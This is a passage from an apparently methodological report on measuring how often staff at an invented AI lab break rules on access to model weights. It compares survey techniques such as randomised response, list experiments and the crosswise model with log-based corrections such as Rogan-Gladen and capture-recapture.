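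Researchers can correct for some known differences between participants and the workforce. Support staff made up 7.8% of the participants but about 16.6% of the company, so counting each of their answers roughly double would restore the balance between departments. This weighting would not help if the support staff who broke the rules were the ones who ignored the invitation.

A lab can also get more replies by making the survey easy to answer. The researchers at the industrial organisation kept theirs short so that it would take up less paid working time and people would be more willing to reply. Reminders help too, although in an anonymous survey they have to go to everyone. The lab can then compare early replies with those that came after a reminder. If the late replies contain more admissions, the people who never replied may have more to admit as well, though this is only a hint.

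### A headline from 14,003 employees

A large sample does not solve these problems. CyberArk (2024), which sells products that control access to accounts, announced that 65% of employees "often bypass cybersecurity policies to make their lives easier". The research firm Censuswide had surveyed 14,003 people in six countries over nine days in October. A random sample of that size would have a margin of error of less than one percentage point.

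CyberArk's announcement does not give a response rate or explain how Censuswide chose the participants, so we cannot calculate the range of possible values as we could for the Dutch company. It also omits the wording of the question and the period it covered, so "often" could mean every day or a few times a year. One of CyberArk's examples of a workaround is using a personal device as a wifi hotspot, which some employers may well permit.

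The claim became looser as others repeated it. *Security Snippets*, a commentary on the survey by the law firm Hogan Lovells, describes the 65% as people who circumvent their employer's practices "in some form or another", which could include someone who did it once.

The figure is almost the same as the Dutch survey's 64%, but only by coincidence. One is the share of people who say they often bypass policies of any kind, and the other is the share of people at a single company who had installed unapproved applications for client projects, so they don't support each other. Neither figure would help an AI lab estimate how many of its staff copy weights to the wrong machine.

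### Answers that make people look good

Social desirability bias is the tendency to give answers that make one look good. The evidence is mixed on whether anonymity reduces it, even though nobody can punish or admire an unknown person. *I never reuse passwords!* (Abels, Smith and Ortloff, 2025) reviews earlier research in which people made more embarrassing admissions when they answered alone on a computer. It also cites analyses of many studies that found little difference between survey methods, and notes that some bias remains even in anonymous online surveys. People may want to think well of themselves, or may not believe the promise of anonymity. Methods such as randomised response go further than anonymity by letting chance decide whether a person answers truthfully.

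Another approach is to use "forgiving" wording, which makes an admission easier by first giving a reason for the behaviour. An example is "The approved machines are often busy. Last quarter, did you load weights on another machine?" Researchers in Slovenia tested such wording on 414 employees at three companies that run critical infrastructure. They divided the employees into four groups and gave each group a version of the same survey with a different mixture of positive, negative and forgiving statements.

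No version worked best for every behaviour, although combining forgiving statements with a mixture of positive and negative ones showed some promise. A lab therefore can't assume that a sympathetic introduction will produce honest answers about weights. It could run a similar experiment by giving each of two wordings to a random half of its staff, but with 60 people in each half, only a large difference would be distinguishable from chance.

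Researchers can also try to measure respondents' bias toward flattering answers. Abels and colleagues developed 13 true-or-false statements about security and privacy, each describing something admirable that few people do or something frowned upon that many people do. Somebody who claims to do all the admirable things and none of the frowned-upon ones is probably giving flattering answers elsewhere too. Scores had a correlation of 0.43 with those on an older, general test of the same tendency, but the two tests clearly did not measure the same thing.

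This scale would be a poor fit for an AI lab, because Abels and colleagues validated it only for people without a background in computer science. In an early trial with 41 people, those with such a background gave watching films illegally a median score of 5.5 out of 7 for social desirability, while the others gave it 3. They also rated reading terms and conditions higher. Engineers may disagree with the general public about which answer looks good, so their scores could be misleading.

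Kurowski found no significant link between people's answers about compliance and their scores on a general test of social desirability. This is weak evidence that the bias is absent, because with only 54 participants, a correlation below about 0.27 would not have been significant.

### Comparing answers with records

Recording people's behaviour is the most direct way to check whether they describe it accurately. *Can People Self-Report Security Accurately?* (2017) compared survey answers from 122 people with six weeks of data on their behaviour. The two correlated for only a relatively small number of behaviours, most of which involved a specific action that people take regularly. People cannot report behaviour they did not notice, and they are seldom thinking about security when they use a computer.

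Redmiles, Zhu and colleagues (2018), in *Asking for a Friend*, reached a more encouraging result for one behaviour, installing software updates. They had records of 517,932 computers that had installed one of 11 updates, and the messages announcing those updates. They showed these messages to 2,092 people and asked how soon they would install the update or advise a friend to install it.

| Source | Median time to update |
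|---|---|
| Computer records | Within a few weeks |
| Survey: "What would you do?" | Within a week |
| Survey: "What would you advise a friend to do?" | Immediately |

People claimed to be faster than the computers in the records, and recommended that a friend be faster still. The researchers had expected the question about a friend to feel less personal, but the answers to it were further from the records, probably because people gave the advice they thought was right. A scenario survey that asks what an invented colleague *should* do could have the same effect.

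The survey did reproduce some patterns in the records. In both, people who usually updated quickly were also quicker to install the update in question, although the link was much stronger in the survey, with an average odds ratio of 5.85 compared with 1.55 in the records (1 means no link). The survey did not reproduce finer details, such as computers installing one application's updates more slowly when the update message mentioned a restart.

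The two studies appear to disagree partly because they tested different things. The 2017 researchers tested whether the people who reported a behaviour were the ones who did it. Redmiles and colleagues compared one large group's answers with another group's records. Suppose five people take one, two, three, four and five weeks to install an update, and all of them say they take one week. The median answer is two weeks too short, and the gap might be the same size in another group, but nobody could tell from the answers which of the five is slowest.

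The comparison by Redmiles and colleagues also has weaknesses. The records date from 2009 to 2013 and the survey from 2018, and participants said what they would do rather than what they had done. Both data sets left out people who did not update at all. The researchers looked at how updating habits had changed over time and thought the delay was unlikely to have invalidated their results.

More thorough questionnaires can help somewhat. Sawaya and colleagues compared a new set of 20 questions with an older set of 16, using browser data from 672 people. They tested how well each set predicted who cleared their browsing history, who kept different activities in separate browsers or profiles, and who kept their operating system up to date. The new questions were about 6% to 9% better on a standard measure of predictive accuracy.

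None of this research concerned security workarounds in the workplace. Redmiles and colleagues used records from home versions of a security product, and the 2017 study was about everyday computer users. Admitting to late updates may be slightly embarrassing, but a researcher who admits to copying model weights could lose her job. An AI lab therefore can't use the gap between claimed and measured update times to correct its own survey.

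Comparisons inside workplaces are harder to find. CybSafe, a security company, summarises an experiment that set out to compare how employees said they behaved with how they responded to fake phishing emails. Employees were more likely to fall for messages that contained details about them, and their trust and willingness to take risks considerably influenced what they did. However, people have different reasons for hiding a mistake, such as falling for a phishing email, than for hiding a deliberate shortcut.

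The survey of developers who had overridden a warning about passwords in their code came closer, because it asked them about a recorded override within days of it. However, the records could not confirm their answers.

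## Survey methods that conceal each person's answer

Promises of anonymity only help if staff believe them. Randomised response, which Stanley Warner proposed in 1965, instead uses chance to ensure that no single answer reveals what a person did. List experiments and the crosswise model conceal individual answers in other ways. All three let researchers estimate how common workarounds are, but less precisely than by asking directly.

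### Randomised response with a die

Suppose the invented lab asks its 120 staff, "Did you break a weight-access rule between 1 January and 31 March?" Each person first rolls a die where nobody else can see it. Anyone who rolls one to four answers truthfully. Anyone who rolls a five says yes and anyone who rolls a six says no, whatever they did.

Two-thirds of the staff should therefore answer truthfully, and another sixth should say yes because of the die:

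share of yes answers = (2/3 × prevalence) + 1/6

Rearranging this gives the estimate:

prevalence = (share of yes answers − 1/6) ÷ (2/3)

At the lab's true prevalence of 20%, about 20 people roll a five and say yes. About 80 answer truthfully, and 16 of them say yes. That makes 36 yes answers out of 120, or 30%, which the formula converts to an estimated prevalence of 20%.

Someone who broke a rule says yes on five of the die's six faces, and someone who did not says yes on one, so a rule-breaker is five times as likely to say yes. Computer scientists call a guaranteed limit on this ratio local differential privacy, and *Optimal Differentially Private Mechanisms for Randomised Response* (2016) treats Warner's method in these terms. The measure of protection is ε (epsilon), the natural logarithm of the largest such ratio, and a smaller ε means better protection. Here ε = ln 5, or about 1.6.

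The method only partly protects each person. Of the 36 people who say yes, about 20 broke a rule and 16 did not. A manager who saw one person's yes and knew the overall prevalence could raise their estimate of the chance that this person broke a rule from 20% to 56%. Repeating the question would weaken the protection further. If the lab asked again about the same quarter with a new roll, a rule-breaker would be 25 times as likely as anyone else to answer yes both times.

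The lab could choose another device, but better protection costs precision:

| Device | Share told to answer truthfully | How much likelier a yes is from a rule-breaker | 95% range around the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two coin tosses | 1/2 | 3 times | ±15 points |
| Six-sided die | 2/3 | 5 times | ±10 points |
| Ten-sided die | 4/5 | 9 times | ±7 points |

In each row, the remaining people are split evenly between a set yes and a set no.

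### When the die beats a direct question

The ranges in the table come from the luck of the roll. Whatever a person did, the chance of one of the two answers is 5/6 and of the other 1/6, so each answer has a variance of 5/36. Even if all 120 staff reply and follow the instructions, the standard error of the estimate is:

√(5/36 ÷ 120) ÷ (2/3) = 0.051, or 5.1 percentage points

The 95% range is therefore about ±10 points. The lab could easily count anywhere from 28 to 44 yes answers, which would give prevalence estimates from 10% to 30%. For a single team of 20, the range would be about ±24 points, so team-level results would be nearly worthless.

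Groenewoud (2015), in *Privacy and Survey Research*, gives a formula for surveys of a random sample. It would put the lab's standard error at 6.3 points, but that figure includes sampling error. The lab has asked everyone, so the only noise comes from the die.

Asking all 120 staff directly adds no such noise, but it underestimates the rate by 10 percentage points if half of the 24 rule-breakers deny what they did. If only six deny it, the error is 5 points, about the same as the standard error of the die method. Randomised response is therefore the better choice only if more than about a quarter of the rule-breakers would deny it when asked directly but answer honestly when using the die.

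It also has to work on staff who have nothing to hide. About 16 innocent staff will roll a five and have to say yes to something they did not do. If half of them refuse, the lab loses eight yes answers and the estimate falls by 10 points, which would cancel the benefit of persuading the 12 deniers to tell the truth.

### List experiments

In a list experiment, people report how many statements on a list are true of them, without saying which. The lab could give 60 randomly chosen staff four innocent statements about the last quarter, such as "I attended a conference" and "I reported a fault with my computer". The other 60 would get the same four plus "I broke a weight-access rule". If the average count was 1.7 for the short list and 1.9 for the long list, the lab would estimate from the difference of 0.2 that 20% of staff had broken such a rule.

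No die is involved, but the innocent statements create a lot of noise. Suppose the number of innocent statements that apply to a person has a variance of 0.8 and is unrelated to rule-breaking. The extra statement adds 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16 to the variance in the group with the long list. The standard error of the difference is then:

√(0.8/60 + 0.96/60) = 0.171, or 17 percentage points

The 95% range is about ±34 points, so the lab's estimate could plausibly fall anywhere from −14% to 54%. A list experiment would need about 1,350 staff to match the precision of the die method with 120. With its actual staff, the lab would do better with a direct question unless at least 21 of the 24 rule-breakers would deny breaking the rules.

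Blair, Coppock and Moor (2020) calculated in *When to Worry about Sensitivity Bias* that estimates from a typical list experiment are about 14 times as variable as those from a direct question put to the same number of people. Half of the participants never see the sensitive statement, and the innocuous statements add noise to the other half's answers. With 1,000 participants, lying would have to shift the direct question's estimate by more than 5.5 percentage points before a list experiment became more accurate.

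Researchers can get a more precise estimate by giving everyone two lists and adding the sensitive statement to the first list for half the sample and to the second list for the other half. This roughly halves the variance and would narrow the lab's range to about ±24 points. They can also choose innocent statements that seldom apply to the same person, so that totals vary less. Fewer people then reach the maximum on the long list, where an answer of "five" reveals that the person has broken a rule.

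Blair and colleagues also collected 264 list experiments from over 30 years and compared each with a direct question about the same topic. Where researchers had expected people to hide something, direct questions gave estimates that were on average only 4 percentage points lower than the list experiments did. The gap was about 8 points for selling one's vote and close to zero for prejudice based on race, religion or sexual orientation. These gaps may partly reflect weaknesses in the list experiments, since the researchers seldom knew the true figures. In 98 of the 264 experiments, the sample was so small that a direct question would probably have been closer to the truth.

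An average of 4 points suggests that people lie in surveys less than researchers fear, but the lab shouldn't assume that its own staff are as honest. Blair and colleagues argue that people distort their answers only if they have someone in mind who might learn the answer, would prefer a particular one, and could punish them for giving another. An employer who can dismiss rule-breakers meets all of these conditions unless staff trust the survey's anonymity.

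### The crosswise model

The crosswise model replaces the die with an innocent question whose answer the employer does not know. The lab could ask staff two questions: "Did you break a weight-access rule last quarter?" and "Is your mother's birthday in January or February?" Staff report only whether their two answers match. The lab should not use people's own birthdays, because it probably has those in its personnel records.

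About one person in six has a mother born in January or February. A rule-breaker gives two different answers if the mother was born in any other month (probability 5/6). Someone who followed the rules gives different answers only if she was born in one of those two months (probability 1/6). These are the same odds as with the six-sided die, so the lab can use the same formula, with "different" in place of "yes". The protection and the ±10-point range are also the same.

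The advantage is psychological, because nobody has to make a false confession and neither "same" nor "different" looks like the safe answer. Careless answers are a bigger danger, because people who click at random choose "different" half the time, which pulls the estimate towards 50%. If nobody at the lab had broken a rule but 10% of staff clicked at random, the estimated prevalence would be 5%.

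### Use in surveys about work

Several researchers have used randomised response to ask about computer misuse. *Applying the Randomized Response Technique to Elicit Truthful Responses to Sensitive Questions* (Kwan, So and Tam, 2010) tested the method in two studies of software piracy and found that people were more willing to disclose what they thought and did. *Applying the Randomized Response Technique in Business Ethics Research* (Chu, So and Chung, 2018) reported a similar result from an online survey about employees' misuse of company information systems. It also adapted the method to rating scales to study how the severity of punishment affected attitudes to misuse.

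*Bayesian randomized response technique with multiple sensitive attributes* (Chung, Chu and So, 2018) develops a statistical method for analysing several concealed answers together and uses it to look for personal and organisational causes of misuse. A lab could in principle use it to test whether people who wait longest for access break more rules. With 120 staff, though, the noise would probably hide all but the strongest relationships.

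More disclosure is encouraging, but it doesn't prove more honesty, since people who misunderstand the instructions may also say yes. People may also understand the instructions but not trust them. *Sample Survey on Sensitive Topics* (De Schrijver, 2012) examined this in an online survey about unethical behaviour at work, which 272 people began. Some used two online dice much as the lab participants used a single die. For the others, the dice decided whether they answered the sensitive question or an innocent one.

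Participants rated statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 6 (strongly agree):

| Statement | Set answers | Innocent question |
|---|---|---|
| The instructions were clear | 5.4 | 4.7 |
| I am confident that my answers are secret | 4.8 | 4.8 |
| This seems more like a game than real research | 4.1 | 4.0 |
| I do not trust this questioning method | 3.2 | 3.1 |

De Schrijver describes trust as low in both groups. That seems a little harsh, because many people apparently believed their answers were secret, but an average near the middle of the scale on the last statement is not reassuring. About a fifth of each group gave up during the randomised questions. De Schrijver did not ask how much people would have trusted a direct question. De Schrijver also recruited participants through friends, family and social media, so a survey run by an employer might well inspire less trust.

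One participant would have preferred real dice to electronic ones, and another suspected that the survey had saved his network address. Some had to answer honestly on all three rolls and doubted that the rolls were random. Each roll had a 75% chance of requiring an honest answer, so 42% of people should get three in a row. A lab could hand out ordinary dice and explain beforehand that this result is common.

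Respondents' distrust can make an estimate unusable. Groenewoud describes a survey of 7,293 Dutch employers about illegally employing foreign workers, which produced an estimated prevalence of −2.9%. A negative estimate means that fewer people said yes than would be expected from the dice rolls alone. On the four most sensitive questions, 61.5% of employers gave only the respectable answers, when the expected share was just 43.5% even if no company had broken the law.

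Correcting for employers who had apparently ignored the dice raised the estimate to 7.6%, and correcting for companies that did not take part raised it to 9.4%. Groenewoud could partly check the survey's estimates because the sample included 436 companies that labour inspectors had visited. The inspectors had found violations at 17.4% of these companies, and the survey estimate for them, corrected for ignored dice, was 17.8%. The two figures are close, but they should not necessarily agree, because the inspectors recorded what they found on one day and the survey asked about a whole year.

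The method worked better among people receiving disability benefits in the Netherlands. Ulf Böckenholt and Peter van der Heijden estimated that about 13% of them protected themselves by not answering as the dice instructed, according to Kellogg Insight's *Surveying Sensitive Topics* (2010). In a related study that used direct questions, about 55% gave self-protective answers. Correcting for the 13% still raised the estimates of rule-breaking by 6% to 70%, depending on the question.

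The invented lab would find such a correction much harder to make. It would expect about 20 yes answers from the die alone, so if it got only 10, it would know that many people had ignored the instructions. If it got 25, it could not tell whether few people had broken a rule, or many had and some of them had refused to say yes.

### A test against a known vote

The best evidence for randomised response comes from a referendum. In 2011, Mississippi voters rejected an amendment declaring that life begins at conception. A poll the day before had suggested it would pass, apparently because many opponents were unwilling to tell pollsters their view. Rosenfeld, Imai and Shapiro later telephoned 2,655 people who had voted in that election and asked about the amendment in several ways (*An Empirical Validation Study of Popular Survey Methodologies for Sensitive Questions*, 2016). They compared the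 answers with the official results in 19 counties, where 65.3% of voters had opposed the amendment.

| Method | Average error in the estimated "no" vote | Share who did not answer |
|---|---|---|
| Direct question | 24 points too low | 19% |
| List experiment | 15 points too low | 2% |
| Randomised response | 4 points too high | 13% |

Randomised response was clearly the most accurate of the three methods. The researchers deliberately chose counties where opposition was unexpectedly high, so the direct question may have done worse than it would elsewhere. They also let people practise first, which they think is important.

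The result is harder to interpret because the design differed from the lab's die. People tossed a coin and said yes if it landed on heads or if they had voted yes. Otherwise they said no. The coin therefore hid the opponents who tossed heads but exposed those who tossed tails, because only they could correctly say no. The lab's die, by contrast, leaves some doubt about every answer.

Mistakes could also have moved the estimate closer to the true result. Of the people who answered, about 31.6% said no, and doubling this to allow for the coin gives 63%, close to the true 65.3%. But in the practice round, which asked whether people had voted at all, about 8% said no when everyone should have said yes. If four of those 31.6 percentage points came from mistaken answers, the estimate without them would have been only 55%. Rosenfeld and colleagues checked for this and found that counties with more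 mistakes in the practice round did not have higher estimates of the "no" vote. This makes it less likely that mistakes raised the estimate, but does not rule it out.

### Innocent people counted as guilty

A more direct way to look for such mistakes is to ask about something that is true of almost nobody. Höglinger and Diekmann (2017), in *Uncovering a Blind Spot in Sensitive Question Research*, surveyed 1,685 members of a German online panel and asked whether they had ever received a donated organ or had Chagas disease, a tropical infection extremely rare in Germany. Direct questioning gave estimates of practically zero for both, while the crosswise model gave 8% for receiving an organ and 5% for Chagas disease.

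In the same survey, the estimate of excessive drinking was 12 points higher with the crosswise model than with a direct question. Researchers had usually taken such a gap as a sign of honesty, because they assumed that people hide bad behaviour but never invent it. The transplant question shows that this assumption can be wrong. Comparing an estimate with a known total doesn't solve the problem either. Höglinger and Diekmann tested the crosswise model on school qualifications, and the researchers already knew each person's qualifications. The overall percentage was about right only because false admissions and false denials had cancelled out.

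To separate the two kinds of error, researchers need to know what each person did, so Höglinger and Jann (2018), in *More is not always better*, gave 6,505 online workers a chance to cheat. In one game, participants won $2 if they reported rolling a six on a digital die, and the researchers recorded the actual roll. In the other, participants won by saying that they had correctly predicted a roll. The researchers couldn't identify individual cheats in this game, but they could estimate how many there were because honest players win only one time in six.

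The researchers then asked participants whether they had reported honestly, using direct questions, the crosswise model or one of two older forms of randomised response. The older forms produced no fewer false answers than direct questions. The crosswise model got more cheats to admit cheating but also counted more honest players as cheats, so none of the three indirect methods did better overall than direct questions.

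This appears to contradict the Mississippi result. People answering an anonymous online survey may have had little reason to fear a direct question, whereas the voters were talking to an interviewer who had phoned them. The voters also used real coins and had a practice round. These differences could explain the disagreement, but nobody has tested them all in one experiment. A review of 35 years of research, cited by Höglinger and Jann, found that randomised response was on average more accurate than direct questions. Most of those studies used paper forms or in-person interviews, and later online studies have generally been less encouraging.

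### Newer work and open disputes

In *False Positives and the “More-Is-Better” Assumption in Sensitive Question Research*, Wolter and Diekmann (2021) repeated the test with rare conditions on 2,607 students in Germany and 3,203 people in Switzerland. The crosswise model gave estimates of up to 15% for things that practically nobody had experienced. Wolter and Diekmann traced the error partly to people who rushed through the survey and partly to innocent questions whose answers did not have the expected frequencies. List experiments did much better, with no significant error in five of six tests.

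Other researchers have found false admissions in list experiments. Wolter and Diekmann cite one in which 12% of participants appeared to have been invited to dinner by the prime minister of Singapore. In another, which checked answers against voting records in London and New Zealand, the list made more people who had voted appear not to have voted than direct questioning did. It did not make non-voters more honest, yet its overall estimate looked more accurate than the one from direct questioning.

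Supporters of the crosswise model have responded with their own experiments. In *Nothing but the truth?*, Hoffmann, Meisters and Musch (2021) surveyed 1,946 students about an embarrassing traffic behaviour and instructed some of them to make a good impression. This instruction badly distorted the direct answers but left the crosswise estimates unchanged. The result shows that the method is hard to fake, although questions that are hard to fake may also be hard to answer correctly. In *More than random responding* (2022), the same researchers tested whether random answers could explain the model's higher estimates and defended its validity.

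*A Meta-analysis of Studies on the Performance of the Crosswise Model* (Schnell and Thomas) combined results for 141 questions and found that crosswise estimates were on average 4.9 points higher than direct ones. This difference is about the same size as the false positive rate for Chagas disease in the German panel, so the average does not show whether the model uncovers hidden behaviour or produces false positives.

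A lab using any of these methods can include a question whose true answer is always no, such as whether people used an office that had not yet opened. With 120 staff, this check would catch only a serious failure. The die alone could produce an estimate of up to 10% for the unopened office, so a false-positive rate of 8% could not be distinguished from chance. Four such questions, each with a new roll of the die, would narrow the range from ±10 points to about ±5, but would also lengthen the survey and give people more chances to lose patience with rolling it.

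## Combining logs, interviews and surveys into one estimate

The hypothetical lab's logs flag some people who complied and miss others who did not, and its survey depends on people admitting what they did. Comparing the logs with the survey can partly correct these errors, but the lab first has to know which workarounds to look for.

### Which method to use first

Interviews should come first, because a lab cannot search its logs for a workaround it doesn't know about. Once a researcher mentions that colleagues load weights for each other while requests are pending, the lab can work out what traces this leaves. It can then count the workarounds that leave traces in the logs and use a survey to ask about those that don't, such as using a colleague's unlocked computer. If the survey comes last, the lab can also ask respondents whether the security team has already contacted them about a breach,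 which makes one of the estimates below possible.

Kirlappos and colleagues took a similar approach at the multinational they studied. They checked their interview findings against a survey of 1,488 staff, then proposed tracking workarounds through records that companies already keep. Gaps in some of these records would reveal workarounds. For example, an employee who has not opened the company's network storage for several days may be keeping files somewhere else. An AI lab could look for researchers who report test results for a model but have no logged read of its weights.

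If there is little time for interviews, an open survey question can supplement them. In *Case Study*, Hielscher, Friedauer and colleagues asked staff at a German car-parts supplier which security rules they found disruptive. Sixty-five people named 125 causes, most often to do with logging in. These complaints suggest where to look for workarounds, though they are not workarounds themselves.

### Five methods in one hospital study

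The list of 15 ways in which nurses avoid barcode checks comes from Koppel, Wetterneck and colleagues (2008), in *Workarounds to Barcode Medication Administration Systems*. They combined five methods at five American hospitals, and recorded which methods had provided evidence of each type of workaround:

| Method | What the researchers did | Types documented, out of 15 |
|---|---|---|
| Observation | Watched nurses give medicine | 13 |
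| Failure analysis | Mapped each step with staff and listed what could go wrong | 13 |
| Staff meetings | Joined discussions of alerts, overrides and other problems | 10 |
| Interviews | Questioned nurses, pharmacists and managers | 6 |
| Override logs | Analysed one month of records | 3 |

Only observation showed that nurses left the scanner's cart in the hallway when they took the scanner into a patient's room, so they could not see a warning that they had the wrong patient. The risk that nurses would give a dose without checking for a new order came up only in the failure analysis.

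The logs documented the fewest types of workaround but covered by far the most events. Nurses overrode the check for 10.3% of 307,698 doses, and the system required a reason each time. They gave missing or unreadable wristbands as the reason for 3,631 overrides of the separate patient identity check. The researchers used these reasons to decide what to observe next and what to ask in new interviews.

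The 10.3% does not measure how common workarounds were. Some overrides were unavoidable, and some workarounds, such as scanning a spare copy of a patient's barcode stuck to a doorframe, required no override. In about three-quarters of the overrides for medicines, the nurse reported only that the barcode would not scan. The failure analysis covered one hospital and the logs came from four others, so the table is not a fair comparison of the methods. The study is a good model for finding kinds of workaround, but it did not estimate how many nurses used them.

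### Correcting for missed people and false flags

Suppose analysts at the invented lab check its alerts against the exception records, and 17 of the 120 staff still appear to have broken a rule. That is 14%, but the logs have missed some rule-breakers, and some of the 17 may have complied. Rogan and Gladen published a correction for this problem in 1978, for use with medical tests. Edwards, Zivich and colleagues (2026), in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, derive it by adding up the true and false positives:

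share flagged = (sensitivity × prevalence) + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)

Rearranging this gives the correction:

prevalence = (share flagged + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Sensitivity here is the share of rule-breaking people, rather than reads, that the reviewed logs flag. If it is 50% and specificity is 95%, the estimate is (0.142 + 0.95 − 1) ÷ (0.5 + 0.95 − 1), or 20%. This matches the lab's true figure of 24 rule-breakers among 120 staff. Flagging half of the 24 gives 12 people, and wrongly flagging 5% of the other 96 adds about five, for a total of 17, or 14.2% of staff.

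The same 17 flagged people can produce very different estimates:

| | Specificity 90% | Specificity 95% | Specificity 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity 30% | 21% | 37% | 45% |
| Sensitivity 50% | 10% | 20% | 27% |
| Sensitivity 80% | 6% | 12% | 17% |

A security team that overestimates its detector's sensitivity would therefore report too little rule-breaking. Specificity matters just as much. If it were 85%, the logs would flag about 18 people even if nobody had broken a rule, and the formula would give a negative prevalence. A negative estimate means that the assumed values are wrong or that chance produced unusually few flags.

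In an East African example from Edwards and colleagues, 12 of 225 pregnant participants (5.3%) tested positive on a rapid HIV test. The correction lowered this to 2.4%, with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points. The standard error is so large mainly because the specificity estimate came from only 32 people without HIV, one of whom tested positive.

Even if the lab knew both values exactly, chance would affect which rule-breakers it caught. *Utilizing a Capture-Recapture Strategy to Accelerate Infectious Disease Surveillance* (Ge, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) gives a variance formula that accounts for this when researchers have tested everyone in a group. For the lab, the formula gives a 95% range of about ±12 percentage points around the 20% estimate.

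### Measuring sensitivity with test events

The lab could measure sensitivity by staging harmless breaches. It could put a dummy file of random numbers in the weight store and ask volunteers to read it from unapproved machines, through borrowed logins or without approval. A senior manager should agree to the tests in advance and be able to stop an investigation before it disrupts anyone's work. The analysts should not know which events are tests, since they might otherwise look harder than usual. Afterwards, the lab removes the test events from its totals. It can check specificity by having volunteers do fully approved work and counting how often the analysts flag it.

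A few tests are not enough for a precise estimate. If analysts flag 10 of 20 staged breaches, the true sensitivity could plausibly be from 30% to 70%, which puts prevalence between 14% and 37%. If they flag 50 of 100, the prevalence range narrows to 17–26%.

Tests modelled on known workarounds can overstate sensitivity by a lot. Suppose 12 of the lab's rule-breakers used methods the security team knew about, and the logs flag 80% of them. The other 12 used methods the team had never considered, and the logs flag only 20% of them. Overall sensitivity is 50%, but if the team stages only the breaches it knows about, it will measure 80% and estimate prevalence at 12% instead of 20%. Edwards and colleagues explain that, in general, the values for sensitivity and specificity must also hold for the people in the main study. The lab can come closer to meeting this requirement by basing its tests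 on workarounds from the interviews, or by inviting researchers who use the weights every day to design some of the tests.

Tests can also err in the other direction, by understating the chance of catching a person. One staged read measures the chance of catching one read, but the correction needs the chance of catching a person, and the lab's rule-breakers made about two forbidden reads each. If the logs catch each read 30% of the time, independently, they catch someone who makes two reads 51% of the time (1 − 0.7²). The second read doesn't raise the chance of detection if the person repeats a method the logs can't detect.

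### Estimating how many people nobody has found

Capture–recapture can estimate the number of rule-breakers without test events. Ecologists developed it to count animals. *A mark and recapture perspective on vaccination touchpoints* gives the example of an ecologist who catches ten fish, marks them and puts them back in the lake. The next day she catches 20, and four have marks. If a fifth of all the fish have marks, the lake holds about 50.

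A similar method works with people and doesn't require their names. *Population Size Estimation From Capture-Recapture Studies Using shinyrecap* (McIntyre, Fellows and colleagues, 2022) describes its use with groups such as sex workers and people who inject drugs. Researchers hand out a memorable object, such as a bright bracelet, and later survey people to ask whether they received one.

At the lab, a letter from the security team can take the place of the bracelet. The team questions the 17 flagged people, clears five and writes to the 12 whose breaches it has confirmed. In the anonymous survey, nine of the 84 people who reply admit a workaround, and four of those nine say that they received a letter. Chapman's formula, a version of the fish calculation adjusted for small numbers, gives:

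(12 + 1) × (9 + 1) ÷ (4 + 1) − 1 = 25 people

The letters and the survey together include 17 rule-breakers (12 + 9 − 4), and the formula gives an estimate of about eight more who appear in neither. The variance formula in *Refining capture-recapture methods to estimate case counts in a finite population setting* (Doerfler, Mao and colleagues, 2025) gives a standard error of about six people. The 95% range for the total therefore runs from the 17 already found to about 37.

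The overlap is so small that a slight change in it would shift the estimate considerably. If three of the nine had received a letter, the estimate would rise to about 32, and if five had, it would fall to about 21. *Estimating the Undetected Burden of Respiratory Syncytial Virus Hospitalizations in Adults* also reports wide ranges when few cases appeared in both sources.

The two sources must also cover the same people and period, and count each person once. *Size estimation of injecting drug users (IDU) using multiplier method* describes removing possible duplicates because one person could use several treatment centres. If two of the lab's staff had received two letters each, the 12 letters would have gone to only ten people, and the estimate would drop to 21.

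The lab should leave background questions off this survey, because anyone who admits a workaround and mentions a letter must be one of 12 people the security team can name.

### The independence assumption

Chapman's formula assumes that the two sources are independent. A letter must not change how likely someone is to admit a workaround, and people whose workarounds appear in the logs must be no more willing to admit them than people whose workarounds do not.

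If people found by one source are more likely to appear in the other, the overlap will be too large and the estimate too low. For example, someone who has received a letter may see no point in denying the breach. If this led two more of the 12 people with letters to admit a breach, the survey would find 11 people, six of them with letters, and the estimate would fall from 25 to 21. Staff who know how to avoid the logs may also ignore surveys. Neither source would then find them, and the estimate would again be too low.

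If people in one source are less likely to appear in the other, the overlap is too small and the estimate too high. For example, people who received a letter might be afraid to admit their workaround in the survey. If two of the four who mentioned a letter had denied their workaround instead, the survey would have found seven people, two of them with letters, and the estimate would have risen to 34.

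The lab cannot test independence with only these two sources. *Accuracy of fatal occupational injury registration in a high-income country* discusses the same problem with records of deaths at work in Norway. If the police and labour inspectors know of a death, the doctor probably hears that it was work-related and writes this on the death certificate, so one record makes another more likely. *Performance of French medico-administrative databases in epidemiology of infectious diseases* recommends at least three sources, because checking whether two are dependent requires a third. But with about 24 rule-breakers, the lab would have too few people in each combination of three sources to learn much.

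A more reliable solution, used by Doerfler and colleagues, is to make one source a random sample. To estimate how many breast cancer patients in Atlanta had suffered a recurrence, they combined existing reports with a review of the records of 200 randomly chosen patients. The lab could choose 40 of its 120 staff at random and examine their reads closely. Suppose it finds four rule-breakers who had not received letters. Because it examined a third of the staff, those four represent 12 people. Adding the 12 rule-breakers who had received letters gives a total of 24. Ge and colleagues recommend drawing the sample after the first source has closed, so that being selected cannot influence who appears in that source.

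This works well in medicine because a patient's file usually shows whether the cancer came back. Forty of the lab's staff would have made about 16,700 reads, and reviewing them all at 15 minutes each would take more than 4,000 hours. Reviewing only the 1,000 or so reads that other records do not explain would take about 250 hours, but it would miss a fifth of the breaches in the earlier audit example.

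### From two estimates to one range

The Rogan–Gladen correction puts prevalence at 20%, and capture–recapture puts it at 21% (25 of 120). Their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if the methods were independent, because both calculations depend on the same log investigation and are closely related. Four of the nine people who admitted a workaround in the survey had received a letter, which gives an estimate that the security team catches 44% of rule-breakers. Dividing the 12 letters by 4/9 gives 27 people, the same result as Chapman's formula without its adjustment. Public health researchers call this calculation the multiplier method. *Population size estimation of transgender women and men in Bhutan*, for example, divided the membership of a community organisation by the share of survey participants who said they belonged to it.

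The survey can also rule out some assumptions about the logs. A sensitivity of 80% implied a prevalence of 12%, or about 15 people, but the lab already knows of 17, so 80% is too high unless some of the admissions were false. The lab could reasonably report that at least 14% of its staff broke a rule, that the best estimate is a little over 20%, and that the figure could be as high as 37% if its logs catch only 30% of rule-breakers. Averaging the 20% with the survey's raw 10.7% would make no sense, because the raw figure leaves out rule-breakers who lied or did not reply.

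### When the sources disagree

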